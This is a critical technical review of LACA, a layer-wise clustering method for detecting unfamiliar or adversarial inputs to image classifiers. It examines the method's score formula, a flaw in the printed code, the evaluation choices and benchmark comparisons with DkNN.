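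The large gap between UMAP and the other projections is hard to interpret, because each variant's silhouette is computed on the map that variant produced. UMAP pulls neighbours together, which raises the silhouette even if every image stays in the same cluster. In the example with five points, moving 8 and 10 to 8.9 and 9.1 raises the average from 0.80 to 0.89. The clusters keep the same members, so any credibility score based on which classes they contain would not change. Lehmann ranked the variants by silhouette only. A fair comparison would compute the credibility scores with each variant and check which variant's scores best separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

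There is better evidence that UMAP helps clustering find real classes, at least on easy data. The umap-learn documentation describes a test that clusters MNIST images, starting from their raw pixels, and compares the clusters with the true digits. The score is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. k-means with ten clusters scored 0.37 on the pixels. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, scored 0.05 after PCA to 50 dimensions, where it assigned only 17% of the images to clusters and treated the rest as noise. After UMAP to two dimensions, it assigned 99% and scored 0.92. The test did not include k-means after UMAP, the combination LACA uses.

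DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN, finds the number of clusters automatically. Comparing it with k-means is fairer in one respect, since both work on the same UMAP maps. But the silhouette favours compact clusters, and DBSCAN readily forms long, thin ones. Points at opposite ends of such a cluster are far apart, which increases $a$. LACA also picks $k$ to maximise the silhouette, which gives k-means a further advantage on this measure.

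umap-learn calls k-means "a poor choice" after UMAP because the clusters on the map are not necessarily round. It recommends HDBSCAN or something similar, and describes a typical pipeline that reduces the data to 10 to 20 dimensions instead of 2. Lehmann's comparison includes neither HDBSCAN nor a map with more than two dimensions. He did try two other clustering algorithms, OPTICS and agglomerative clustering, and reports that they did not work at all on these activations.

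### What LACA has to store

To assign a new image to a cluster, LACA must repeat the same steps with the same settings. For each layer, Lehmann and Ebner therefore store the projection model (PCA followed by UMAP) and the k-means model, which amounts to a list of cluster centres. They also record which classes each cluster contains. The centres and records take up almost no space.

With ordinary UMAP, LACA has to keep the training examples in some form, so the advantage Lehmann claims over DkNN, that LACA does not need to keep the training data, is only partly real. UMAP uses a new point's nearest neighbours among the training examples to add it to a finished map. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* lists a setting for how thoroughly UMAP searches for these neighbours, and another implementation, documented in *Carry out an embedding of new data using an existing embedding*, can start the new point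 at the weighted average of their positions. LACA therefore still does the neighbour search it was supposed to replace, but on at most 50 numbers per image instead of up to 12,544. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with UMAP* notes that this step slows down in proportion to the size of the training set. The step also assumes that new data resemble the training data, which an out-of-distribution detector cannot count on.

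UMAP would still need much less storage than DkNN. For Papernot and McDaniel's small MNIST network, it would have to keep 50 numbers per training image at each of the first three layers and 10 at the last, plus two map coordinates per layer. Together with the PCA directions, that comes to about 11 million numbers, or 44 megabytes, compared with DkNN's 953 million and 3.8 gigabytes. An index to speed up the search would add to this. Sainburg and colleagues' parametric version of UMAP would avoid the search, because a small neural network computes each new image's position directly, without the training examples.

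## How do the clusters' class records become one score?

Once k-means has divided the training images into clusters, LACA counts the class labels in each cluster and stores each class's share. For a new image, it only has to find the image's cluster at each layer and look up the stored shares. The 2021 version returned only a yes or no. Lehmann and Ebner turned this into a credibility score in 2022, and Lehmann describes both versions in full.

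### Two sets of shares

The class-distribution statistic describes what a cluster contains. For cluster $h$ and class $c$, it is

$$p_h(c) = \frac{\text{training images of class } c \text{ in cluster } h}{\text{all training images in cluster } h}$$

Suppose a digit classifier has three layers, and one cluster at the second layer holds 6,000 training images, of which 61% are sevens, 23% nines, 12% fours and 4% ones. Lehmann assumes that the training data contain some outliers, so he counts a class as present only if its share exceeds a threshold $t$. With $t = 0.05$, the digit 1 is excluded and the cluster's class set is {4, 7, 9}.

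The cluster-distribution statistic describes where the images of one class end up. It uses the calibration images, which go through the same projection and cluster assignment as any new image:

$$q_c(h) = \frac{\text{calibration images of class } c \text{ in cluster } h}{\text{all calibration images of class } c}$$

If the calibration set contains 80 sevens and 48 of them fall into the cluster above, then $q_7(h) = 0.60$. For each class, the shares add up to 1 across a layer's clusters. As with DkNN, held-out images are more representative of new images than the training images are.

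### Weighting the layers

Early layers mix the classes, while at the last layer a single class typically makes up at least 90% of a cluster. LACA therefore gives each layer a weight based on how strongly single classes dominate its clusters. For each cluster, it subtracts the second-largest class share $p''_h$ from the largest, $p'_h$. It averages these gaps over the $k_l$ clusters of layer $l$ and then scales the averages so that they add up to 1:

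$$g_l = \frac{1}{k_l}\sum_{h}\left(p'_h - p''_h\right), \qquad w_l = \frac{g_l}{\sum_m g_m}$$

The cluster above has a gap of 0.61 − 0.23 = 0.38. If the layer's other four clusters have gaps of 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.27, the mean gap is 0.4. If the mean gaps are 0.1 at the first layer and 0.9 at the third, dividing each layer's mean gap by the total of 1.4 gives weights of 0.071, 0.286 and 0.643.

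Lehmann calls this a simple approach, and it loses some information. A cluster split evenly between two classes has a gap of 0, and so does an even mixture of all ten, although the first narrows down the class far more. A cluster of 50 images counts as much as one of 10,000. The scaling also hides how good the clusters are overall. If the mean gaps were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, no layer would separate the classes well, but the weights would still be 0.071, 0.286 and 0.643.

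### The yes-or-no test of 2021

LACA can't directly check whether a new image lies near training images of its own class at every layer, because nobody knows its true class. Instead, it checks whether any class would fit at every layer. If $h_l(x)$ is the cluster into which image $x$ falls at layer $l$, and $C_l$ is the class set of that cluster, the classes shared by all layers are

$$C(x) = \bigcap_l C_l\big(h_l(x)\big)$$

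The test returns 1, for in-distribution, if at least one class is left, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an image of a 7 falls into clusters with the class sets {1, 4, 5, 7, 9}, {4, 7, 9} and {7}. The digit 7 is in all three, so the image passes. Now suppose the network receives a handwritten Japanese character whose clusters have the class sets {0, 2, 3, 6}, {3, 5, 8} and {1}. The first two sets share 3, but the third contains only 1, so no class is in all three and the test flags the image.

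A cluster that contains all ten classes cannot rule out any of them, so in a network whose early layers have badly mixed clusters, nearly all exclusions come from the late layers. The test also treats a class that makes up 6% of a cluster the same as one that makes up 96%. Lehmann and Ebner considered the detection rate insufficient. The first paper was only meant to find out whether clusters could detect unfamiliar images, and its yes-or-no results were hard to compare with DkNN's credibility.

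### The score of 2022

Lehmann describes a case that the test handles badly, in which an image passes because of a class that barely exceeds the threshold in one of the image's clusters and is much more common in a different cluster. The few training images of that class in the image's cluster could be outliers, and the new image could be another outlier or not belong to any class. K-means may also have produced poor clusters. The credibility score is meant to deal with such cases by accounting for how often images of the class fall into that cluster.

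For every class $c$ in $C(x)$, LACA looks up the share of the class's calibration images in the image's cluster at each layer and takes the weighted mean. The final score is the highest of these means:

$$s(x,c) = \sum_l w_l\, q_c\big(h_l(x)\big), \qquad s(x) = \max_{c \in C(x)} s(x,c)$$

If $C(x)$ is empty, the score is 0. It is also 0 if any share $q_c$ in the calculation is 0.

Only one class is left for the image of the 7. Suppose that, of the 80 calibration sevens, 24 fall into the image's cluster at the first layer, 48 at the second and 76 at the third.

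| Layer | Class set of the image's cluster | Mean gap | Weight | Share of calibration sevens | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.30 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 4, 7, 9 | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.60 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.95 | 0.611 |

The score is 0.80, whereas an unweighted mean would be 0.62. Lehmann introduced the weights to keep the early layers from lowering every score. The Japanese character still scores 0, whatever its shares are.

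The weights give the first layer little influence on the mean. If its share were 0.01 instead of 0.30, the score would only drop from 0.80 to 0.78. This matters for adversarial examples. Lehmann observed on his maps that these images start near training images of their original class and end near those of another class at the later layers. Suppose an attacker alters a 1 until the network classifies it as a 7. If the image's early clusters contain both digits, 7 can remain among the shared classes. With shares of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.95, the image scores 0.69, not far below the real 7. Early layers can lower a score substantially only if they leave no shared class or contribute a share of 0.

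### A mismatch between the equation and the printed code

Lehmann also prints a short Python program for the score, but it doesn't match the equation. The program multiplies the share by the layer weight for each shared class and each layer. It then returns the largest product, without first adding up the products for each class. For the image of the 7, it would return 0.61 instead of 0.80. Since no share exceeds 1, the result can't exceed the largest layer weight.

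The mean scores that Lehmann reports fit the equation. His CIFAR-10 network used six layers, and at $t = 0.01$ its ordinary test images had a mean score of 0.848. To produce that mean, the printed program would need to give one layer a weight of at least 0.848. No gap can be larger than 1, so the mean gaps of the other five layers could total at most 0.18. But the six include the output layer and the one just before it, and single classes should dominate the clusters at both. If the two had equal gaps, neither could have a weight above 0.5.

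The MNIST network gives even clearer evidence. With three layers, the mean score was 0.963. The program could produce that score only if two of the layers had mean gaps that added up to less than 0.04. That is very unlikely, because Lehmann found well-separated clusters in this data as early as the first layer.

The listing has another error. Read as ordinary Python, its loops stop before the last layer. The version that Lehmann and Ebner printed in 2022 also returns the largest single product, but it starts by intersecting the first layer's classes with an empty list, so no class can remain and every image would score 0. Lehmann's later listing corrects this by starting from the first layer's classes. The listings were probably written as illustrations, separately from the code that produced the results, so the equation is a better guide for reproducing LACA.

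### What the number measures

The score is built from the probability of the cluster given the class. It is easy to mistake this for the probability of the class given the cluster, which would say more about whether a label is right. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{j} P(h \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

Suppose the digits are equally common, and one cluster receives 90% of the fours, 90% of the nines and nothing else. An image in this cluster gets 0.90 at this layer, although the cluster doesn't indicate whether the image is a 4 or a 9. Now suppose a small cluster receives only sevens written with a crossbar, which make up 5% of all sevens. Every image in it is a 7, but the layer's contribution before weighting is only 0.05.

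This makes some sense for a score meant to measure familiarity. The fours and nines are typical images even if they are hard to tell apart, and a crossed 7 is unusual even if its class is obvious. But the crossed 7 is still in-distribution, and an alarm based on the score would treat it like an image from a different source.

Lehmann does not distinguish the two probabilities. He writes that the share could also come from the class-distribution statistic, and that he chose the calibration set for calibration purposes. But the two statistics would measure different things even if they used the same images. His argument for the layer weights has the same problem. He reasons that the shares are low at early layers because the clusters there contain many classes in even proportions. Such a mix makes $p_h(c)$ low, but $q_c(h)$ is low only if each class is spread over many clusters. If ten classes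 all fell into one cluster, each would have a $q_c$ of 1. The gap would be close to 0 in this extreme case, so the weights would at least keep the meaningless shares from counting.

*Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) uses the probability of the class given the cluster. Its method, CFCP, needs a probability for each label to build a set of plausible labels, and each label's share of the cluster's calibration examples is a natural starting point. If a cluster were split equally between fours and nines, each label would get a probability of about 0.5, which shows an ambiguity that LACA's score does not show.

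LACA's choice also affects what a normal score looks like. A new image of class $c$ lands in cluster $h$ with a probability of about $q_c(h)$, and the layer then contributes that same number before weighting. The average contribution for ordinary images of the class is therefore

$$\sum_h q_c(h)^2$$

which is the chance that two random images of the class fall into the same cluster. Suppose the sevens divide as follows, with the shares from the worked example in the first column.

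| Layer | Largest share | Other shares | Average for ordinary sevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

If we ignore other shared classes and zero shares, the weighted average for ordinary sevens is 0.72. The image in the worked example fell into the most common cluster at every layer, so its 0.80 is the highest score it could have received as a 7. The missing 0.20 reflects how widely the sevens are scattered and is not evidence against this image.

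The maximum score varies by class. If 60% of the "baseball" images showed players and the rest showed balls, and the two groups fell into different clusters at a late layer, the player images would score 0.60 at that layer and the ball images 0.40. Images from a class that stayed in one cluster would score 1. A single alarm threshold for all classes would therefore tend to reject ordinary images more often when their class includes several visual types.

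LACA uses the calibration images only to fill in the shares. Unlike DkNN, it does not rank the new image among them. A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that the image fits better than any particular fraction of ordinary images, and an alarm threshold of 0.05 does not imply a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The score is also coarse, because it depends only on which clusters an image falls into. Two images in the same clusters at every layer always get the same score, even if one lies at a cluster's centre and the other at its edge. The SVHN network's 7, 5, 12 and 10 clusters allow at most 4,200 combinations. LACA could compute every possible score in advance and store them in a table, but finding each image's clusters would still be the slow part.

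### One zero is enough

A share of 0 means that a cluster contains training images of a class but none of that class's calibration images. Lehmann concludes that those training images may be outliers and that the new image is also an outlier or out-of-distribution, so he sets the score to 0. This is a reasonable argument against that one class, but LACA gives the whole image a score of 0 even if another class fits well.

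In the worked example, the digit 9 is present in the image's clusters at the first two layers. Suppose it also makes up 6% of the cluster at the third layer, just above the threshold, so 7 and 9 are both shared classes. The image still scores 0.80 as a 7. But if no calibration 9 falls into the third cluster, the score drops to 0. If nines made up only 4% of the cluster, LACA would ignore them and return 0.80.

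The rule conflicts with taking the maximum over the shared classes. Adding a candidate can normally only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, but under this rule it can reduce the score to 0. Small calibration sets make such zeros more likely. The text and the program agree on the rule in both publications, so it is not another coding error.

A simple repair would be to drop only the class with the zero share and return 0 if no class is left. Another option is to avoid zeros altogether. Lavi and colleagues do this by mixing each cluster's label counts with a general expectation, or prior. If $N_{hc}$ is the number of calibration examples of class $c$ in cluster $h$, $S_h$ is the number of all calibration examples in the cluster, and $\pi_c$ is the expected share of the class, the smoothed share is

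$$\hat p_h(c) = \frac{N_{hc} + \beta\,\pi_c}{S_h + \beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the prior. With 50 examples in the cluster, none of them a 9, an expected share of 0.1 and $\beta = 5$, the smoothed share is 0.5/55, or about 0.009. The class becomes unlikely but remains possible. (The counts need not be whole numbers, since CFCP divides each example among several nearby clusters.) The same kind of smoothing would work for LACA's shares, with the prior spread over clusters instead of classes. It would make the score less abrupt, but LACA would also lose some of the zeros that it now gives to images that really are unfamiliar.

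### Rating the input or the prediction

The equation doesn't use the class that the network predicts. LACA finds the best-fitting shared class, which Lehmann expects to be the true one, and returns only its score. The network may have predicted a different class.

Suppose an image's third-layer cluster is 92% nines, 6% fours and 2% other digits. The image's clusters at the earlier layers also contain fours and nines, so 4 and 9 are shared classes. The layer weights are the same as before.

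| Class | Share at layer 1 | Share at layer 2 | Share at layer 3 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

LACA returns 0.81. If the network predicts 4, a user who sees "4, credibility 0.81" will think that the training data strongly support the answer, when the support is actually for 9. To rate the prediction, one would score only the predicted class $\hat y$:

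$$s_{\text{pred}}(x) = \begin{cases} s(x,\hat y) & \text{if } \hat y \in C(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives 0.21 for the 4. It needs no more records, and zero shares of other classes would no longer matter. It is also closer to Papernot and McDaniel's definition of credibility. In DkNN, the label with the highest score is the prediction, so the credibility always refers to the predicted label.

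How often the two versions of LACA's score would differ depends on the layers it uses. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, Lehmann included the output layer, where images with similar raw class scores lie close together. An image's cluster there will usually contain the predicted class and few others, so disagreements should be rare. For his networks for larger photographs, he left out the output layer and stopped at the one before it, which provides a less direct check. Lehmann doesn't report how often the best-fitting class and the prediction differ.

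Even the version for predictions is not a reliable test of whether an answer is right. If a badly written 4 lies among the nines at every layer and the network calls it a 9, both versions return the same high score, because the clusters agree with the answer and the versions can detect only disagreement between the two.

Rating the input makes sense for Lehmann's purpose, which is to alert a person to unfamiliar images. Li, Lu and colleagues object that methods of this kind check whether an input produces unusual activations, which is not quite the same as rating the input. An input from another source may produce ordinary activations. The clusters cannot use a feature that distinguishes the two sources if the network has never learned it.

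Experiments with other scores show that a score that detects unfamiliar inputs well does not always detect wrong predictions well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared confidence scores on medical images, including scores based on a network's intermediate layers, and used the same classifier for different scores where possible. It concluded that success at detecting out-of-distribution inputs is not a reliable guide to how well a score detects misclassifications. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores across different causes of failure, and a simple softmax baseline did best overall. Softmax confidence can therefore compare well with other scores at detecting errors even if it measures familiarity poorly.

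In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) recommend using two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is in-distribution and the other indicates that the label is right. To show why, they trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training, and the other used CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at recognising MNIST digits as unfamiliar, but its softmax confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary photographs, so the two tests favoured different networks.

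Their combined measure counts an accepted prediction as a success only if the input is familiar and the label is right. Precision is the share of successes among all accepted inputs, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of familiar inputs. Suppose a system receives 80 familiar and 20 unfamiliar images, and accepts 60 correct predictions, 3 wrong ones and 2 unfamiliar images. Its precision is 60/65, or 92%, and its recall is 60/80, or 75%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

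$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.92 \times 0.75}{0.92 + 0.75} \approx 0.83$$

Li, Sha and colleagues search for the pair of thresholds with the highest F1. Using two scores can never give a lower F1 than using one alone, because a low enough threshold on the other score stops it from having any effect. But the search uses the evaluation data, including the unfamiliar images, so an engineer who has to set the thresholds in advance may gain less.

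In such a system, LACA's score could test whether an image is familiar, and softmax confidence could test whether its label is right. In the example with the 4 and the 9, the image would pass the familiarity test with a score of 0.81, so the softmax test would have to catch the error. The benefit of the familiarity test would probably depend on the unfamiliar images. In experiments by Li, Sha and colleagues, separate familiarity scores clearly improved on softmax confidence alone when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but helped little when they were similar.

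## Does the score separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones?

In every test that Lehmann reports, LACA gave familiar images a higher mean score than unfamiliar or attacked ones. He reports only means, so it is much less certain how well the score separates individual images. On small images, LACA roughly matched DkNN and ran many times faster. On larger photographs, LACA still worked but DkNN failed, and the experiments don't show why.

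### Three networks and their test sets

Lehmann trained one network each on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks correctly labelled 99.05%, 89.94% and 92.42% of their test images, respectively. Both methods used all four layers of the MNIST and SVHN networks and six of the CIFAR-10 network's 20 layers, spread from the first to the last.

For each dataset, LACA and DkNN used the same 750 calibration images, which Lehmann drew at random from the official test set and left out of the evaluation. That left 9,250 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 25,282 for SVHN.

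He tested each network on unfamiliar images from another dataset. The MNIST network received 10,000 handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST, the SVHN network received CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and the CIFAR-10 network received SVHN's house numbers. He also reports the networks' accuracy on these images as 8% to 9%, but that only reflects chance, since a picture of a ship, for example, is not any of the ten digits.

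The remaining test sets were adversarial. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that increases the network's error. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps. The networks correctly labelled 3% to 13% of the FGSM images and less than 1% of the BIM images.

### The gaps between the means

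Lehmann judges a method by the gap between its mean scores on familiar and unfamiliar images. The table gives LACA's gap first and DkNN's second, with LACA's class threshold $t$ set to 0.05.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.757 / 0.718 | 0.703 / 0.663 | 0.716 / 0.714 | 0.758 / 0.712 |
| SVHN | 0.401 / 0.355 | 0.245 / 0.265 | 0.134 / 0.192 | 0.161 / 0.205 |
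| CIFAR-10 | 0.298 / 0.293 | 0.575 / 0.354 | 0.307 / 0.343 | 0.290 / 0.301 |

LACA has the larger gap in seven of the twelve comparisons. DkNN leads on all three attacks against the SVHN network and on BIM and PGD against the CIFAR-10 network. Lehmann concludes that LACA slightly outperforms DkNN, though he later calls their performance similar.

LACA and DkNN perform similarly at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. LACA's average gap is 0.445 and DkNN's is 0.426, but nearly all of that difference comes from FGSM on CIFAR-10. Both methods average 0.43 over the other eleven comparisons.

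The gap between scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends far more on the data set than on the method. For both methods, it is about 0.7 on MNIST and less than half that on most of the other tests. BIM was hardest for LACA on the SVHN network, where attacked images had a mean score of 0.500, compared with 0.634 for ordinary ones.

### What a difference of means leaves out

The gap between the mean scores on ordinary and unfamiliar images depends on the scale of the score. Halving every LACA score would halve its gaps without changing how it ranks the images. DkNN's p-values average only about 0.5 on ordinary SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, so its gap there could not have been much larger than 0.5 even if every unfamiliar image had scored 0. LACA's mean on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 0.751, so its gap there could have been as large as 0.751.

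Dividing the means instead of subtracting them reverses the ranking. On SVHN, the mean score of unfamiliar photographs was 29% of the mean for ordinary inputs with DkNN and 37% with LACA. By ratio, DkNN does better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, all except FGSM on CIFAR-10. Ratios are no more trustworthy than differences, since adding a constant to every score would change the ratios. But because the ranking depends on which of the two is used, it doesn't establish which method is better.

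LACA's higher scores on familiar images are also not an advantage over DkNN, because the two methods' scales differ. In their 2022 paper, Lehmann and Ebner describe LACA as better than DkNN on these images at $t = 0.01$ and $t = 0.05$ because its mean score is higher.

The means don't show how much the two groups of scores overlap, which is what matters in practice. Suppose familiar images average 0.75 and unfamiliar ones 0.45, about the same as LACA's means for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. If every image scored exactly its group's mean, any threshold between the two would separate the groups perfectly. Now suppose 75% of the familiar images and 45% of the unfamiliar ones score 1, and all others score 0. The means are the same, but rejecting every image with a score of 0 would catch only 55% of the unfamiliar images and would also reject a quarter of the familiar ones. This case is plausible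 because LACA returns 0 whenever an image's clusters have no class in common.

The usual way to measure overlap is a ROC curve. It shows what shares of familiar and unfamiliar images would pass at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, it is 1 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. Lehmann reports neither ROC curves nor AUROC.

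For DkNN, we can estimate the AUROC from the means. If the scores of ordinary images spread evenly between 0 and 1, then an unfamiliar image with a score of $u$ loses to a random ordinary image with probability $1 - u$. Averaged over all unfamiliar images, this gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx 1 - \text{mean credibility of the unfamiliar images}$$

DkNN's means of 0.146 for the SVHN network and 0.229 for the CIFAR-10 network therefore suggest AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.77. The shortcut doesn't work for MNIST, where many scores tie.

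Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, measured DkNN's AUROC directly on their own networks. Averaged over seven sets of unfamiliar images, it was 0.95 for house numbers and 0.79 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the estimate. The house-number figure is higher, perhaps because two of the seven sets were pure noise, which may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar than photographs.

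The same shortcut doesn't work for LACA, because we don't know how its scores for ordinary images are distributed. LACA's AUROC could be well above or well below DkNN's. Lehmann could have computed the AUROC without further experiments, since he must have had the individual scores to average them.

### How much depends on the run

The lead in seven of twelve comparisons also depends on $t$. Lehmann compared three values of $t$ on the same test sets that he used to compare LACA with DkNN.

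| Threshold $t$ | Comparisons in which LACA has the larger gap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 of 12 |
| 0.05 | 7 of 12 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 12 |

Raising $t$ removes classes from the clusters' records, so it lowers the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the mean for familiar images fell from 0.848 at $t = 0.01$ to 0.751 and then to 0.358 as $t$ increased. The best value of $t$ lowers the scores of unfamiliar images most relative to those of familiar ones, and finding it requires unfamiliar images. This undercuts one of LACA's advantages, that it needs no unfamiliar images in advance. A fair test would have chosen $t$ on one collection and measured the gaps on another.

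Lehmann and Ebner's 2022 paper allows a rough check of how stable the results are, because they ran the same tests as the thesis and obtained nearly the same means. The networks' accuracies on the unfamiliar collections also match to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the networks were probably the same and only the random choice of calibration images differed. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, subtracting the paper's means gives a gap of 0.297 for LACA and 0.305 for DkNN. In the thesis, LACA had the larger gap, at 0.298 compared with 0.293 for DkNN.

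A shift of this size is expected. With 750 calibration images and no ties, choosing a different random set of them would typically move DkNN's mean on ordinary images by about $1/\sqrt{12 \times 750}$, or 0.01. Two of LACA's seven leads are smaller than that: 0.002 for BIM on MNIST and 0.005 for house numbers on CIFAR-10. Training a new network would probably change the results more, but Lehmann trained only one per data set and gives no error bars.

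The 2022 paper also tested a fourth attack, a variant of PGD that is not in the thesis. Against this attack, DkNN had the larger gap on all three networks, though on MNIST only by 0.729 to 0.728. With this attack included, LACA led in 6 of 15 comparisons at $t = 0.05$. Lehmann and Ebner wrote that LACA "almost achieves the performance of DkNN", and favoured $t = 0.1$ for recognising unfamiliar images. The scores in the thesis are practically the same, but the preferred value there is $t = 0.05$, because the comparison is based on gaps instead of on each mean separately.

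### Attacks that ignored the detector

The adversarial tests are weaker evidence than they may seem, because FGSM, BIM and PGD are designed only to make the network choose a wrong class. An attacker who knew about LACA would also try to keep the credibility score high. The attack that Papernot and McDaniel aimed at DkNN's first layer should work on LACA's without changes, because images with nearly the same activations usually fall into the same cluster. Lehmann did not test this or any other attack on the clusters.

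Some of the attacks were also strong enough to make the images look damaged. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, PGD could change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.3, and FGSM changed each value by 0.1. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) limited its attacks on similar photographs to 8/255, or about 0.03. Larger changes fool the network more reliably, but they are also easier to detect. LACA's one large win, on FGSM for CIFAR-10, may reflect its response to heavy noise more than its response to careful attacks.

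A smaller problem is that the test sets also differ. Lehmann averages over all attacked images, including those the network still labels correctly, while Capelli and colleagues count only images the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The difference should be small for BIM, but 13% of the CIFAR-10 images kept their correct label after FGSM.

### Running time

LACA's clearest advantage is speed. Scoring the 25,282 ordinary SVHN images took 38.6 seconds with LACA and 1,171.7 seconds with DkNN, or about 1.5 and 46 milliseconds per image.

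| Network | DkNN | LACA ($t = 0.05$) | DkNN time divided by LACA time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 314.7 s | 16.2 s | 19 |
| SVHN | 1,171.7 s | 38.6 s | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 684.1 s | 42.3 s | 16 |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | 2,613.5 s | 188.9 s | 14 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 1,955.5 s | 213.6 s | 9 |

The exact ratios mean little. The threshold $t$ should hardly affect the running time, but on SVHN LACA took 57.1 seconds at $t = 0.01$ and 42.7 at $t = 0.1$, so the measurements probably vary by tens of percent for unrelated reasons. In 2022, Lehmann and Ebner measured 83.4 seconds for LACA on SVHN and 143.0 on CIFAR-10. At those speeds, LACA was 14 times as fast as DkNN on SVHN and 5 times as fast on CIFAR-10. DkNN took about as long then as it did later, so LACA probably improved because of better code rather than a faster computer. Better code might also have made DkNN faster,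 since it spends much of its time on a search that others have worked hard to speed up.

Even so, LACA was faster on every test set in both publications, and it seems safe to assume that it really is at least several times faster. It may still be too slow for driver assistance, which Lehmann gives as an example. LACA took about 67 milliseconds per image on the dog photographs, which are only 128 by 128 pixels, while a camera that takes 30 pictures a second allows about 33 milliseconds for each.

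### Leaving out early layers

Early layers produce the most activations, so they take the most time. Lehmann repeated the tests without the first layer he had used and, for CIFAR-10, ran another test without the first two. The table shows the gaps for unfamiliar images, with LACA at $t = 0.05$.

| Network | Layers left out | LACA | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.757 | 0.718 |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.567 | 0.752 |
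| SVHN | 0 | 0.401 | 0.355 |
| SVHN | 1 | 0.425 | 0.381 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.293 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.359 | 0.343 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.361 | 0.384 |

Each layer is another point at which LACA can reject an image, so leaving one out tends to raise all scores. A layer helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones if leaving it out raises the unfamiliar images' scores more. On MNIST, leaving out the first layer raised the mean score for ordinary digits only from 0.881 to 0.963, but it tripled the mean for Japanese characters from 0.125 to 0.396. The first layer had evidently contributed much to rejecting those characters, which fits with the well-separated clusters that Lehmann found there. On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs gained 0.088 and house numbers only 0.027, so the first layer had mostly been lowering the scores of familiar images.

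Lehmann writes that leaving out the first layer significantly reduced detection on both MNIST and SVHN. On SVHN, this is true for BIM, where the gap fell from 0.134 to 0.098, and for PGD, where it fell from 0.161 to 0.136. The gap for FGSM hardly changed, and the gap for unfamiliar photographs grew. On CIFAR-10, the gaps for all three attacks grew by about 0.05. He concludes that early layers can be left out only in networks with many layers. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from only one such network.

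DkNN lost almost nothing when run without the first layer. Its gap for unfamiliar images grew on all three networks. It makes sense that DkNN tends to improve without its early layers, because, unlike LACA, it has no layer weights. Its running time on SVHN also fell from 1,171.7 to 348.7 seconds, while LACA's fell from 38.6 to 26.8, so LACA went from being 30 times faster to 13 times faster. With the first layer left out for both methods, LACA had the larger gap in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four on CIFAR-10, and DkNN led in all four on MNIST.

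Lehmann also tried leaving out late layers instead. He gives no figures but reports that both methods then detected far less.

### Larger photographs

Imagenette and Imagewoof are two small selections from ImageNet. Imagenette has ten mostly unrelated classes, such as parachutes, golf balls and cassette players, and Imagewoof has ten breeds of dog. Lehmann trained an 18-layer network on each, with about 9,000 training images. The Imagenette network labelled 86.17% of its test images correctly and the Imagewoof network 75.02%. Both methods used eleven layers, and each collection served as the unfamiliar images for the other network. These are the mean scores, again with $t = 0.05$ for LACA:

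| Network | Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | LACA | 0.476 | 0.295 | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.193 |
| Imagenette | DkNN | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.763 | 0.749 |
| Imagewoof | LACA | 0.578 | 0.235 | 0.134 | 0.435 | 0.477 |
| Imagewoof | DkNN | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

DkNN gave familiar, unfamiliar and attacked images nearly the same mean score on each network. On Imagewoof, familiar images scored lowest. LACA kept a gap between familiar images and the others in every case, although it was only 0.101 for PGD on Imagewoof. At $t = 0.1$, however, LACA produced no useful scores for Imagewoof either, because the threshold was too high for its mixed clusters.

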